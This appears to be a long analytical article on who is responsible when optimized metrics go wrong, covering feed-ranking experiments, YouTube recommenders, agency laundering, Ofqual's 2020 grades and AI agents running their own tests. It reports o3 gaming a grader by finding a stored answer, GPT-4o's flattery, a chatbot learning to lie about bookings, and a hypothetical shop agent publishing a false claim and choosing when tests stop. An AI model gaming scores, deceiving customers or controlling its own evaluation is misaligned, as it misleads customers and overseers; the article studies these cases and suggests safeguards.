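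More data is a weak defence against adversaries because they may already have abandoned the tricks it records. A designer can instead make gaming less rewarding or rely on signals that are hard to fake, as in strategic classification. With an AI agent, she can also put the feedback out of the agent's reach. Demski and Garrabrant discuss *decoupled* learning, in which information about how good a situation is comes from a different situation, so a corrupted situation doesn't supply its own evaluation. Running the grader on a separate machine applies the same idea and would have blocked o3's search for the stored answer.

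Demski and Garrabrant expect the variants to appear at increasing levels of optimization, roughly in the order regressional, causal, extremal and adversarial. A firm that has dealt with noise may therefore face the other problems only when it trains a stronger model or attracts more determined marketers. Adversaries also have a reason to wait until testing is over, so good results from a mild test are weak evidence that a metric will remain reliable under stronger optimization.

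## What evidence can show who was optimizing

The most direct way to test whose adaptation a failure depends on is to stop one party from adapting while the others continue, and see whether the failure still happens. On a social media platform, engineers could freeze the ranking model's weights while managers keep launching variants and creators keep responding. In a second trial, managers could suspend launches while the model retrains and creators respond. In a third, the platform could hide from creators how well their posts do. If angry posts still dominate the feed when the weights are frozen and when launches stop, but not when creators can't see their results, the failure depends on the creators adapting.

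Freezing a party is different from removing it. A frozen ranker still sorts posts, using what it learned earlier and the points that staff assigned. Removing the ranker also removes the staff's choices, so the result can't separate the model's role from the firm's. The trial must also last long enough for the other parties to respond. A retrained model may respond in one night, but a newsroom may take several months.

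Krueger and colleagues came close to this test in simulations that kept the learner and its metric the same but added or removed an outer loop. In their toy recommender, they gave paired runs the same random seeds so that early luck would affect both alike. They kept their other two tests extremely simple, since in a complicated setting a learner may fail to act on an incentive only because it lacks the ability or data.

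Most of the experimental evidence comes from outside researchers changing what a few users see, since they can't hold a platform's launches or its creators' behavior constant.

### Ranked, chronological and reordered feeds

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranker would have shown each of 806 users with the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Each user rated both sets, mixed together in random order. The tweets that the ranker chose expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards the user's political opponents, by 0.24.

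Users might be responsible for the extra anger if they follow angry people or want to read the angriest tweets from the people they follow. Comparing the ranked feed with a chronological one controls for whom they follow. To control for what they want to read, Milli and colleagues asked them, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see tweets like it. Users rated the ranker's choices very slightly higher than the chronological feed's overall (by 0.06 standard deviations) but rated its political tweets lower (by 0.18). Their deliberate preferences therefore can't fully explain the extra anger.

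Both feeds came from the same moment, so neither users nor creators could adapt between them. The difference between the feeds must come from the ranker, including whatever Twitter's staff had built into it. In April 2023 the ranker predicted ten kinds of engagement, and the comparison can't show how the result would have changed if staff had picked different ones.

An experiment can give more direct evidence about the firm's choices by changing what the ranking rewards. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 9,386 people to their usual feeds or to one of five alternatives for up to six months around the 2024 US election. A browser extension intercepted the top 30 to 50 items sent by Facebook, Reddit or X, then reordered, removed or added posts before the user saw them. One alternative moved up posts showing compassion or reasoning and moved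 down insults and outrage. Another inserted news from 95 credible outlets.

The time people spent on each site is the most useful result for attribution. If a ranker arranges posts to maximize time, rearranging them should reduce it. Averaged over the five alternatives, active use fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 on X. X's ranker was apparently not getting as much desktop time from these users as it could have, which is evidence against it maximizing time. It may have been maximizing something the extension couldn't measure, such as use on phones. However, one of the five alternatives, which replaced political posts with ones that both Republicans and Democrats were likely to value, reduced time on X.

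### Effects that remain after the ranker has gone

A test that switches a ranker off can make a harmful ranker look harmless. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid 4,965 X users to use either the ranked or the chronological feed, assigned at random, for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. About a quarter had been using the chronological feed beforehand, so the experiment tested the effects of turning the ranker on as well as off.

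Turning the ranked feed on increased engagement and moved users' political opinions in a conservative direction, by 0.12 standard deviations on a combined index. Turning it off had no detectable effect on those opinions. A small sample doesn't explain the difference, since 3,759 people started on the ranked feed and only 1,206 on the chronological one.

Gauthier and colleagues found a likely reason in the accounts that people followed. Among users who started on the chronological feed, 11.7% of those who switched to the ranked feed followed at least one conservative account afterwards, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed. Users who switched from the ranked feed to the chronological feed did not unfollow such accounts. A ranker's effect can therefore persist after the ranker is removed, because users still follow the accounts it led them to. Gauthier and colleagues think this helps explain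 why an earlier experiment, run with Meta, found no effect on political attitudes when it moved Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds.

The two groups of X users had chosen their original feeds, so they may have differed in other ways. Adjusting for age, education and similar characteristics didn't remove the asymmetry, but the survey didn't measure the desire for control, which may be stronger in people who choose a chronological feed.

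These lasting effects also distort the baseline in a comparison like Milli and colleagues'. After weeks on the ranked feed, the share of posts from conservative accounts in users' chronological feeds was 9 percentage points, or 60%, higher than in the feeds of users who had never switched. Suppose such posts make up 15% of a user's chronological feed before she tries the ranked feed and 24% afterwards, while the ranked feed contains 26%. The ranker's measured effect would be 11 points if the two feeds were compared at the start, but only 2 if they were compared afterwards. Milli and colleagues acknowledge that their design doesn't account for this.

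An experiment's result can also depend on when it is run. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) finds through modeling that a chronological feed increases engagement in about a third of months. Gauthier and colleagues point out that platforms can also change their rankers during a study without telling the researchers. An outside experiment may therefore measure a ranker that the firm is still adjusting.

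### Why creators don't respond to a small experiment

A creator decides what to post by looking at her whole audience, but an experiment usually changes the feeds of only a small part of that audience. Suppose a creator has a million followers, of whom 1,000 are in an experiment. The platform's normal ranking shows an angry post to 20% of followers and a calm one to 10%. The experimental ranking shows the angry post to 10% and the calm one to 20%.

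| | Followers who see an angry post | Followers who see a calm post |
|---|---|---|
| Normal ranking for everyone | 200,000 | 100,000 |
| Experimental ranking for 1,000 followers | 199,900 | 100,100 |
| Experimental ranking for everyone | 100,000 | 200,000 |

During the experiment, the publisher still reaches nearly twice as many people with angry posts, so she keeps writing them. The 1,000 people given the new ranking see a different selection from the same supply of posts. If the platform gave everyone the new ranking, she would have good reason to change what she writes, and the supply would change.

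A longer experiment wouldn't fix this. Stray and colleagues think six months was probably enough for users to adjust, since industry experience suggests that adjustment takes about three months. But they say their design cannot estimate the effects of changing the ranking for all users, and that creators' incentives could matter even more than users' influence on each other.

They expect those effects to add to the benefits they measured, which is plausible but untested. Creators' responses can also work against the direct effect of a ranking, as in the model by Immorlica and colleagues.

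A platform could measure these responses by changing the ranking for an entire language community. Creators who write in that language would face the new incentive in full, and researchers could compare their posts with those in similar communities. A reliable comparison would need many communities, because an election or scandal could change what people write in any one of them.

### Recommendations and user choice on YouTube

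Researchers who study extremist videos on YouTube have tried to separate the recommender's influence from users' choices. Of seven studies covered by *Systematic review: YouTube recommendations and problematic content*, six implicated the recommender in leading people towards extremist material.

Many such studies use automated accounts that follow recommendations by a fixed rule. *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations* describes accounts trained to look politically partisan. On a scale from −1 (very left) to +1 (very right), the average slant of their recommendations moved only from −0.75 to −0.79 for the very-left accounts and from 0.77 to 0.79 for the very-right ones as they followed successive recommendations. But an automated account has no tastes, so we can't tell from these figures what a person with the same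 history would have watched.

*Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2023) added that comparison. It used real desktop viewing histories from a panel of US households. For each of 125 histories, most of them heavy in far-right videos, four bots watched the same 60 videos from one person's history so that YouTube would treat them alike. One bot then watched the next 60 videos that person had watched. The other three followed recommendations, with one choosing the top sidebar video, another a random sidebar video and the third a random homepage video.

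On average, the bots that followed recommendations watched less partisan content than the bot that copied the person. The gap was small for people who watched mostly centrist videos and larger for people with more partisan histories. It also widened after a person watched two to four far-right videos in close succession. If the recommender had overreacted to such bursts, the bots that followed it would have drifted further right than the person did.

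In another experiment, bots watched 30 far-right videos and then switched to what a moderate person would watch. Far-right videos disappeared from their sidebar recommendations after another 30 to 40 videos, though a few remained on the homepage after 90. The sidebar in particular followed what the account watched, in either direction.

The experiment by Hosseinmardi and colleagues shows that people chose more partisan videos than they would have seen by accepting recommendations blindly. It does not establish their broader conclusion that viewing mostly reflects individual preferences. The people whose histories the bots copied had been using YouTube with its recommendations all along, so the later videos in those histories reflect both their preferences and the recommender's influence. To estimate what they would have watched without a recommender, researchers would need histories from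 people who had never had one.

*Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels* (Chen, Nyhan and colleagues, 2022) used a survey and browsing records from 1,181 people in 2020. Most viewing of these channels came from a small group who already had high levels of gender and racial resentment. They often subscribed to the channels and reached the videos through links on other sites. When a viewer follows an outside link to a video, YouTube's recommender isn't the immediate cause of that visit, so tracing the route is a simple way to rule it out.

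Subscriptions are harder to interpret. In the journal version of the paper, Chen et al. (2023) call them both "a key indicator of user demand" and a major influence on what YouTube recommends. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* points out that the finding leaves open whether a recommendation first introduced the viewer to the channel. In the X experiment, the ranked feed changed whom people followed, so this possibility is more than theoretical. Nyhan does not think the results clear YouTube of responsibility. In Newswise's *Subscriptions fuel extreme YouTube video views*, he objects that the company hosts the material for free and is "funneling it to subscribers".

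### Before and after a change

When a platform changes its metric for everyone, creators face the full incentive, which is an advantage over a small experiment. But researchers lose the random comparison group and have to rely on timing.

Timing can separate parties that respond at different speeds. In 2012, YouTube's views fell before creators could respond to the new watch time metric, so creators could not have caused the drop. A slow change over the next year would have been more ambiguous, because creators, retraining and later launches could all have contributed. Records from before the change are also essential. The Polish party Civic Platform seemed to become more negative in 2015, so a study that started in 2017 might have blamed Facebook's 2018 ranking change for the party's negativity.

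A change of management can help test claims about the firm. Gauthier and colleagues describe an earlier study of Twitter's 2016 introduction of its ranked feed, which found that the ranker already prioritized right-wing content. Elon Musk didn't buy the company until 2022, so his preferences can't have started the pattern, although they could have strengthened it later. The two studies used different methods, so comparing them can't easily show whether they did.

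Old versions of a platform usually disappear. Early reports that YouTube's recommender radicalized users could have been right when researchers made them, before the company began demoting borderline content in 2019. Testing this would require rebuilding YouTube as it was then, which Hosseinmardi and colleagues believe is impossible. YouTube could have made the test possible by keeping a small group of users on the old ranker.

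Removing a whole platform can also give misleading evidence about its effect. Hosseinmardi and colleagues cite a study which found that shutting down Parler, a right-wing social media site, had little effect on how much conspiratorial content people consumed, because users found it elsewhere. Parler could still have been supplying that content before the shutdown, and other sites may have replaced it afterward.

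### Documents, post-mortems and transcripts

Internal documents can show what a party knew, which metric it watched and which options it rejected. The memos on Facebook's 2018 metric, for example, include a manager's account of the condition Zuckerberg set for a fix. A memo alone doesn't show that a decision had the effect its writer expected. But a randomized test reported in a memo deserves the same weight as a published test with the same design.

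Test records also make it unusually easy to check the firm's role. An investigator who has the results for every variant can apply a different launch rule to them and see which product would have won. Only the firm's selection changes, while the variants and the users' responses stay the same. This works for one decision at a time, because a different winner would have changed what staff built next.

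Courts can force a company to hand over private records, including results that no employee leaked. But each side's lawyers choose which evidence to present to prove or disprove a legal claim, so they may favour documents about what managers knew over the records needed to estimate how much each party contributed.

A company's post-mortem comes from people who can see the whole system but also have a reputation to protect. It is much stronger evidence when staff remove the suspected cause, repeat the process and publish both results. OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update includes no such test.

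The most detailed record of an AI agent's behavior is its transcript, which logs its actions and often its written reasoning. The actions can establish how the agent got a high score, as when o3 searched for the stored answer. The written reasoning is weaker evidence of why the agent used that method.

Agents are much easier to investigate than people because a tester can restore the same model to the same point in a task, move the stored answer out of reach and run it again. An agent that then looks for another weakness in the grader is adapting at run time, while one that keeps trying the old method is probably repeating a habit. Investigators can't rerun January 2018 with a different ranking to see how a newsroom would have responded.

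### When shares don't add up

Even perfect experiments may not show how much of a failure to attribute to each party. Suppose a platform's harm score is 0 if only the ranker adapts, 0 if only the creators adapt and 10 if both do. Freezing the ranker prevents all 10 points of harm, and so does freezing the creators. The two effects add up to 20, twice the harm that occurred, because the same 10 points depend on both parties.

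The Shapley value, a method from cooperative game theory, produces shares that always add up to the total. Each party's share is the average of what it adds when the parties join one at a time, taken over every possible order. Whichever of the ranker and the creators joins first adds 0 and the other then adds 10, so each has a share of (0 + 10)/2 = 5.

The table compares this case with two others. In all three, the harm is 0 if neither party adapts.

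| | Only the ranker adapts | Only the creators adapt | Both adapt | Removal effects | Shapley shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm needs both | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 and 10 | 5 and 5 |
| Either is enough | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 and 0 | 5 and 5 |
| Effects are separate | 4 | 6 | 10 | 4 and 6 | 4 and 6 |

When either party alone can cause the harm, freezing one makes no difference because the other still causes it. An investigator who froze each in turn would conclude that neither mattered. The Shapley shares are 5 and 5, the same as when the harm requires both parties, even though in that case freezing either one prevents all of it. Shapley shares divide a total fairly, but a firm that wants to prevent the failure needs the four original figures.

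Adding the firm as a third party raises the number of combinations from four to eight. Suppose the harm is 10 whenever creators adapt and either the model or the firm adapts too. Freezing the model alone doesn't reduce the harm, because the firm's launches have the same effect, and freezing the firm alone doesn't reduce it either, because the model still adapts. Freezing the creators prevents all of it. The Shapley shares are about 6.7 for the creators and 1.7 each for the model and the firm, but only a trial that freezes the model and the firm together would show that the harm requires at least one of them to adapt.

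Studies rarely test every combination of factors. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) reports a controlled experiment on the joint effect of personalizing rankings and rewarding engagement. Researchers can tell how much each factor contributes to such an effect only if they also test each one alone.

### Grading the evidence

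The table grades evidence by how well it isolates one party's contribution, from strongest to weakest.

| Grade | What the investigator has | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrated by intervention | A trial that changes or freezes one party's optimization while the relevant others can respond | Krueger and colleagues add an outer loop to the same learner |
| Partly isolated | A controlled comparison in which some relevant parties can't respond | Milli and colleagues compare two feeds |
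| Compared | A difference over time or between platforms, without random assignment | Engagement with Republican pages jumps on Facebook but not on Twitter |
| Documented | Records that a party saw the metric and acted on it | A manager's memo reports a condition for a launch |
| Asserted | A claim by a participant or observer | An unnamed Polish party says the ranking made its posts more negative |

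A high grade doesn't guarantee that a result applies to a live product. For example, Krueger and colleagues' experiment has the strongest design in the table but the least realistic setting.

o3's graphics task is top-grade evidence that a trained model can game a score unaided, because the test held every other party fixed during a run. We can only infer how much of the tendency came from training. OpenAI could test this by giving the same task to copies of the model saved at earlier stages of training.

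The best evidence about the firm's role comes from Facebook's test of weaker penalties for clickbait, where a decision based on one month of results would have differed from one based on two years. This shows what a short-sighted firm would select, but only some users had the weaker penalties, so the test gives little idea how creators would have responded to a full launch. The GPT-4o launch reached everyone, but the evidence for what OpenAI's selection contributed comes only from documents, not from an experiment.

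The evidence on outside actors' role in product-search spam comes only from comparing commercial search engines with the research engine ChatNoir. A commercial engine could provide stronger evidence by ranking a random selection of product categories with a different formula for a year. If headphones were chosen and mattresses were not, marketers writing about the two products would face different incentives, and researchers could compare what each group published.

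## Blaming "the algorithm": causes and responsibility

Someone who says "the algorithm did it" may be saying what caused the harm, who was optimizing, or who should answer for the harm. These can differ. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart described a captain who gets drunk and wrecks his ship. His drinking caused the wreck and he has to answer for it, but nobody was optimizing for a wreck.

In *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*, Rubel, Castro and Pham use Hart's story to distinguish several kinds of responsibility. A person has *causal* responsibility if her action is a key part of the explanation for what happened. She has *role* responsibility if it was her duty to look after the matter, as a captain looks after a ship. She has *capacity* responsibility if she could act deliberately and had access to the relevant facts. On their view, moral responsibility requires all three,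 and a person who has it owes others an account of her reasons.

They also think it makes no sense to resent or admire a machine. If they are right, "the algorithm" can be a correct answer to the first two questions but not to the third.

### Agency laundering

Rubel and colleagues use the term agency laundering for hiding one's responsibility for a decision by passing the decision through a technology or some other process. They compare it to money laundering, in which a criminal mixes illegal cash with the takings of an honest business. In their example, the head of a university department wants to abolish a subject without angering the people who teach it. She appoints a committee whose members she knows will abolish it, and tells her colleagues that the committee decided. If she had appointed the committee because she believes in democratic decisions, her explanation would be true and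 she would not be laundering, even if she could predict the vote.

Rubel and colleagues' main case involving software dates from 2017, when the news organization ProPublica found that Facebook let advertisers target more than 2,200 people under the heading "Jew hater", which came from users' own profiles. Facebook's software flagged this audience as too small and suggested adding other categories, such as "Second Amendment". Sheryl Sandberg, then the chief operating officer, said the company had never intended or anticipated such a use. They believe her, but still call this laundering because she didn't explain why Facebook had chosen to sell advertising with so little human checking.

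One objection is that Facebook hid nothing and promised to fix the problem. Rubel and colleagues reply that the promise shows the problem was within Facebook's control. This reply is only partly convincing, since a company may be able to fix a problem it could not have foreseen. Rubel and colleagues concede that Facebook's degree of responsibility depends on what it could reasonably have known.

They don't treat every automated influence on people as laundering. Uber reminds drivers when they are close to an earnings goal, and openly describes this as a way to keep them working. But Uber also predicts when high demand will raise fares. These predictions attract drivers, whose arrival can bring fares back down. Uber's former chief executive said that the market set the price, which leaves out the company's own part in attracting the drivers.

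Agency laundering can also hide the choice of a proxy. Houston's school district used software to rate teachers by their pupils' test results, and over three years the district removed between 20% and 25% of those rated ineffective. It defended the software as a reliable measure of pupils' progress. Rubel and colleagues object that pupils' progress, even if measured reliably, is a poor proxy for how well a teacher teaches. The district, not the software, chose to use that proxy.

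### The moral crumple zone

Blame can also fall on a nearby person who had little control over a machine. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares such a person to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. Blaming the person protects the reputation of the technological system.

Her first example is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator tank, and the operators were relying on the level in a different tank, which stayed full. Managers had also ignored weeks of trouble with the pipe whose blockage began the accident. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse,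 but she objects to blaming only them, because the designers and managers had shaped the conditions in which they acted.

Agency laundering and moral crumple zones put the blame in different places, but either can protect the people who designed or approved a system. Critics of GPT-4o's flattery, for example, could blame OpenAI's hands-on testers for not naming the problem clearly enough, although other people decided to launch.

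### The "mutant algorithm" of 2020

In March 2020 the British government cancelled that summer's school exams in England because of the coronavirus pandemic. These included A-levels, which universities use to select students. In *Letter from Secretary of State for Education to Sally Collier*, Williamson (2020) directed the exams regulator, Ofqual, to have grades calculated from schools' judgements and standardized across schools. The distribution of grades was to follow "a similar profile to that in previous years" as far as possible. Ofqual (2020) replied on 15 April that it would consult on how to standardize the grades, with due regard to this direction.

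Ofqual's staff tested 11 or 12 algorithms, according to evidence in the House of Commons Education Committee's *The Impact of Covid-19 on education and children’s services* (2020). The one they chose lowered 40% of students' A-level results, according to HuffPost UK's *Gavin Williamson Overruled Advice Not To Cancel Exams, Says Ofqual Chair*. Duong notes in *How bad were Ofqual’s grades* that in Ofqual's own tests, the best model disagreed with exam grades about 35% of the time in A-level biology and 50% in French. In some of those cases the exam grade may have been wrong, since Ofqual estimated that a 2018 economics grade had only a 74% chance of being correct.

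After an outcry, the authorities reverted to the schools' grades. On 26 August the prime minister, Boris Johnson, told pupils that their results had been "almost derailed by a mutant algorithm", according to Tes' *PM blames grading crisis on 'mutant algorithm'* (2020). The London Economic pointed out that he had earlier called the algorithm's grades "robust" and "dependable".

Much of the unfairness followed directly from the target, although the word "mutant" suggests that the algorithm had changed in a way nobody chose. Ofqual's chair, Roger Taylor, gave MPs the example of 1,000 students who each have an 80% chance of an A. In a normal year, about 200 of them get a lower grade on the day. To keep the usual distribution, an algorithm has to give a lower grade to about 200 students who never had the chance to sit the exam. In a letter quoted in Civil Service World's *A-Level row*, Taylor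 wrote that the approach had failed to win public confidence even when it was "operating exactly as we had intended it to".

Johnson's remark fits the five conditions that Rubel and colleagues set for agency laundering fairly well.

| Condition | The exam case |
|---|---|
| A party is morally responsible for some matter | Ministers cancelled the exams and set the policy on grades |
| It gives another person or process a part in causing the result | Ofqual's algorithm calculated the grades |
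| It credits that process with good qualities | Johnson called the grades "robust" and "dependable" |
| It thereby obscures its own part | "Mutant" makes the failure look like a malfunction |
| It fails to account for what happened | The remark leaves out Williamson's target |

Blaming the algorithm did little to conceal the ministers' role, though. Williamson's letter was public, and his department defended the cancellation as a difficult but necessary decision to fight the virus. Trendall (2020), in *Johnson blames ‘mutant algorithm’ for exams debacle*, quotes the opposition's reply that ministers had "set out how they wanted the algorithm to work".

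The opposition also accused ministers of making Ofqual a "fall guy", and Ofqual's chief regulator resigned. But Ofqual had far more control than the operators at Three Mile Island. Taylor said Ofqual had first advised holding socially distanced exams, and that it could have rejected the direction but decided not to. Its staff designed the algorithm, with the department closely involved. They knew they couldn't standardize grades in very small classes, which helped private schools. They also knew the method could mark down bright students at schools with poor past results, which they estimated would affect 0.2% of grades.

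Ofqual's staff did the optimizing when they compared algorithms and picked one. The chosen formula would not have adapted if circumstances had changed, so it fails the counterfactual test. Williamson set the target but did not compare the algorithms. Both he and Ofqual had to answer for the result, Williamson because he set the target and Ofqual because it agreed to pursue that target and chose how to do it.

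### Do users choose what they see?

Technology companies sometimes assign users some of the responsibility. In *You and the Algorithm*, Clegg (2021), then Facebook's vice-president for global affairs, objected to accounts that portray people as "powerless victims" of manipulative software. In the full essay, which SmartCompany republished, he compares a feed to a dinner for which one partner buys the ingredients and the other decides what to cook. Facebook users supply the ingredients by choosing friends, pages and groups, and the software ranks the resulting posts.

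Clegg is right that users' choices are among the causes of what they see, as the YouTube experiment with bots showed. But users choose from options the firm has ranked. Clegg says that thousands of posts could be shown to the average person at any moment, far more than anyone will read.

Suppose a user has 1,000 posts available today, 100 of them angry, and has time to see 50. In a random order, about 5 of those 50 would be angry. A ranker that favours anger might show her 25 angry posts. If she opens half the posts she sees, regardless of tone, she opens two or three angry posts with the random order and 12 or 13 with the ranker. Her friends and tastes are the same in both cases, and she chose every post she opened.

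In *Nick Clegg and Silicon Valley's myth of the empowered user*, Carmi (2021) replies that users know too little to be equal partners. In a British survey she worked on, half of the participants liked personalized services, but more than 90% didn't want companies to track their behaviour over time, which personalization depends on. The survey bears on who is answerable, because people who don't know what their clicks do lack some of the capacity that moral responsibility requires, but it can't measure how much ranking changes what people see.

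Clegg wanted to give users more control. He said they could already switch to a chronological feed, but admitted that the option had been hard to find. He also wrote that Facebook's decision makers set the parameters of its algorithms. Because he acknowledged this, his essay is not a clear case of agency laundering, although its title describes a partnership that does not include the company.

### The Los Angeles verdict

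On 25 March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta, which owns Instagram, and Google's YouTube liable for harming a 20-year-old woman, known in court as KGM, who had used both platforms from childhood. *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable* (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026) reports that the jury decided the companies knew the design or operation of their platforms was likely to be dangerous for minors and failed to give adequate warning. Her lawyers had to prove that the companies' negligence was a "substantial factor" in her harm, not the only cause. Nine of the 12 jurors had to agree on each claim, and two consistently dissented.

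The jury put 70% of the responsibility on Meta and 30% on YouTube. It awarded $3 million in compensation and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages, over which the judge had the final say. At that split, Meta's share of the $6 million is $4.2 million and YouTube's $1.8 million. TikTok and Snap had settled before the trial.

Both companies rejected the verdict. Meta said teenagers' mental health is too complex to link to a single app, and its lawyers pointed to KGM's turbulent home life. Google said YouTube is a streaming platform, not a social media site. Google planned to appeal and Meta was weighing its options, according to Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026). The trial was a test case for about 2,000 other lawsuits. A day earlier, a jury in New Mexico had ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading consumers about the safety of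 its platforms. In the next phase of that case, due in May 2026, a judge was to decide whether Meta had also created a public nuisance.

The 70/30 split divides responsibility between two firms, not between a model, a firm and outside actors. The shares add up to 100%, with nothing left for KGM's home life or any other cause, so they are not estimates of how much of her harm each platform produced.

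Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act shields US internet companies from liability for what their users post, so the court told jurors not to consider the content that KGM had seen. The jury therefore had no reason to ask whether creators, who were also possible optimizers, had adapted their videos to hold children's attention. KGM's lawyers concentrated on features such as endless feeds, autoplay and notifications.

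Even for those features, the verdict fits several kinds of optimization. A designer may have created a notification to bring children back, or the company may have launched it because it did better in an A/B test. A model may also have learned when each child was most likely to respond. A jury could find the company negligent in any of these cases if managers knew of the danger and failed to warn users.

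The internal documents shown at the trial are better evidence of what Meta's managers wanted. One said that to "win big with teens, we must bring them in as tweens". Another reported that 11-year-olds were four times as likely to keep returning to Instagram as to competing apps, although the minimum age was 13. These documents suggest that managers wanted young users to keep returning, but they do not show how any particular feature came about.

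### Behaviour that no one chose

Blaming the firm can also mislead if investigators assume that someone there chose the harmful behaviour. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that machines that learn during use can create a "responsibility gap", because nobody has enough control over what they do. One of his examples is a toy that learns its way around a new home and injures a child.

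Rubel and colleagues leave open whether real gaps exist, but they look at more than the moment of injury. A manufacturer that sold the toy without fully testing whether it could knock over a toddler is responsible for that decision. If it then said that machine learning is too opaque for anyone to have foreseen the accident, it would be laundering its agency. This is a good account of who is responsible, but engineers still have to find out how the toy came to behave as it did, and they can't learn that from knowing which company is responsible.

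Suppose a travel company trains a chatbot on customers' ratings, and the chatbot learns to claim that failed bookings went through, as the model tested by Williams and colleagues did. No manager asked for the lie, but the company is still responsible, because it chose to reward ratings and could have compared the chatbot's claims with its booking records. An investigator who searched the managers' emails for an order to lie would find none, and might wrongly clear the company. A court might instead fine the company and force out the managers, but the next round of training would produce the same lie if their successors kept the same reward.

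A firm can also do the optimizing without being responsible for the harm. Suppose a company tests several versions of an app and requires each to pass a safety study by an outside laboratory. The laboratory secretly falsifies its results, and the company launches the version with the highest retention, which turns out to harm people. The company did the optimizing, because its launch rule selected that version. But if it took reasonable care and could not have detected the fraud, it lacked access to the facts that moral responsibility requires, and the laboratory should answer for the harm.

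## AI agents as both experimenter and tested system

In those examples, the companies' products were separate from the people who chose or tested them. An AI agent can be both the product and the tester, because a model that can write a web page can usually also set up a test of the page, read the results and publish the winning version.

### Five jobs, one agent

When a firm improves its product by testing, someone proposes variants, someone builds them, an analyst measures how they perform, and a manager decides which to launch. A reviewer, such as a lawyer or a safety team, can object. In a large firm, different people with different information do these five jobs. The designer of a variant usually can't edit the test records, and the analyst who keeps those records has no variant of their own in the test.

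An agent can take over these jobs one at a time. Suppose the owner of an online shop asks an agent to raise sales. At first it only suggests wording for the page that sells a kettle. The suggestions are good, so she lets it write the pages. She then connects it to the software that splits visitors among versions, and lets it read the sales figures and send her a summary. After a month of approving every recommendation, she tells it to publish the winning version itself, which leaves her only the job of objecting.

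One day the agent tests ten versions of the kettle page on 10,000 visitors each. On the current page, 400 visitors (4%) buy the kettle. On a version claiming that the kettle keeps water hot for six hours, when the manufacturer says two, 500 (5%) buy it. Chance typically produces a gap of about 0.3 percentage points between groups of this size, so the gain is probably real. The agent publishes that version and builds all of the next day's versions from the six-hour claim. Suppose 40 of the 400 buyers would have returned their kettles, but 150 of the 500 do. Recorded sales have then risen by a quarter, but customers keep 350 kettles instead of 360.

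The agent may not have meant to deceive anyone. It may have got the figure wrong by accident, and the error stayed in because it increased sales in the test. But if the agent notices which claim increased sales and tries "eight hours" next, it is optimizing at run time.

### What merging the jobs changes

The agent can write many more variants per day, but the benefit is limited because the shop has no more visitors to test them on. With 100,000 visitors a day, ten versions get 10,000 each. A thousand versions get only 100 each, and if 4% of visitors buy, the typical gap between two versions due to chance alone is nearly 3 percentage points. The version with the highest sales rate would mostly be lucky. To make use of its speed, the agent needs a measure that doesn't require new visitors, such as a score calculated from past data or a panel of simulated buyers, but this is another proxy that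 the agent can game.

Merging the roles of experimenter and tested system also removes people who might have stopped the six-hour claim. A colleague who checked the page against the manufacturer's description would have caught it. Managers can overrule such a colleague, as OpenAI's did when testers were uneasy about GPT-4o, but they have to hear the objection first.

One system now also has access to the owner's goal (say, satisfied customers), the metric (sales) and the details of the test (such as a midnight cutoff). An offer that expires at 11 p.m. would bring forward purchases that customers were going to make the next week, and the test would record them as gains. The agent may also control when the test stops. If it compares two identical pages after each of ten equal batches of visitors, and stops as soon as the difference is significant at the usual 5% level, it will find a false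 difference about 19% of the time. Impatient analysts make the same mistake, but an analyst who wrote neither page has less reason to stop when a particular one is ahead.

The owner can use an agent without accepting any of this. She can fix the length of each test in advance and keep the sales records on a system that the agent can read but not change. She can approve each page herself, although she will soon stop reading them if there are hundreds a day. She can also hold back a measure that is outside the agent's target, such as returns after 30 days, which would have exposed the kettle page. If she later adds returns to the target, she will need a different held-out measure.

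### Models trained to win over simulated audiences

Such an agent might use simulated customers as a cheap judge. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested what happens when models learn from simulated audiences. It used two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on three tasks: selling products listed on Amazon, campaigning for real political candidates, and posting about news stories. For each product, candidate or story, the model wrote two messages. Twenty simulated people, all played by GPT-4o mini with different life stories, gave their thoughts and picked one message. Training then made the model more likely to write messages like the majority's choice. A second method, text feedback, also trained the model to predict the audience's thoughts.

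El and Zou then had GPT-4o check messages about new items for false claims and other harms. The table gives some of their results for text feedback.

| Task and model | Contests won against the untrained model | False claims before training | False claims after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
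| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

Harm rose in 18 of 20 comparisons across both training methods when populist rhetoric and encouragement of unsafe behaviour are also counted, even though the models were explicitly instructed to stay truthful. Most of the increases were small in absolute terms. The abstract's most striking figure, a 188.6% increase in disinformation, is Qwen's rise from 1.66% to 4.79% of posts, while Llama's disinformation fell on the same task. The abstract also pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but these come from different training methods.

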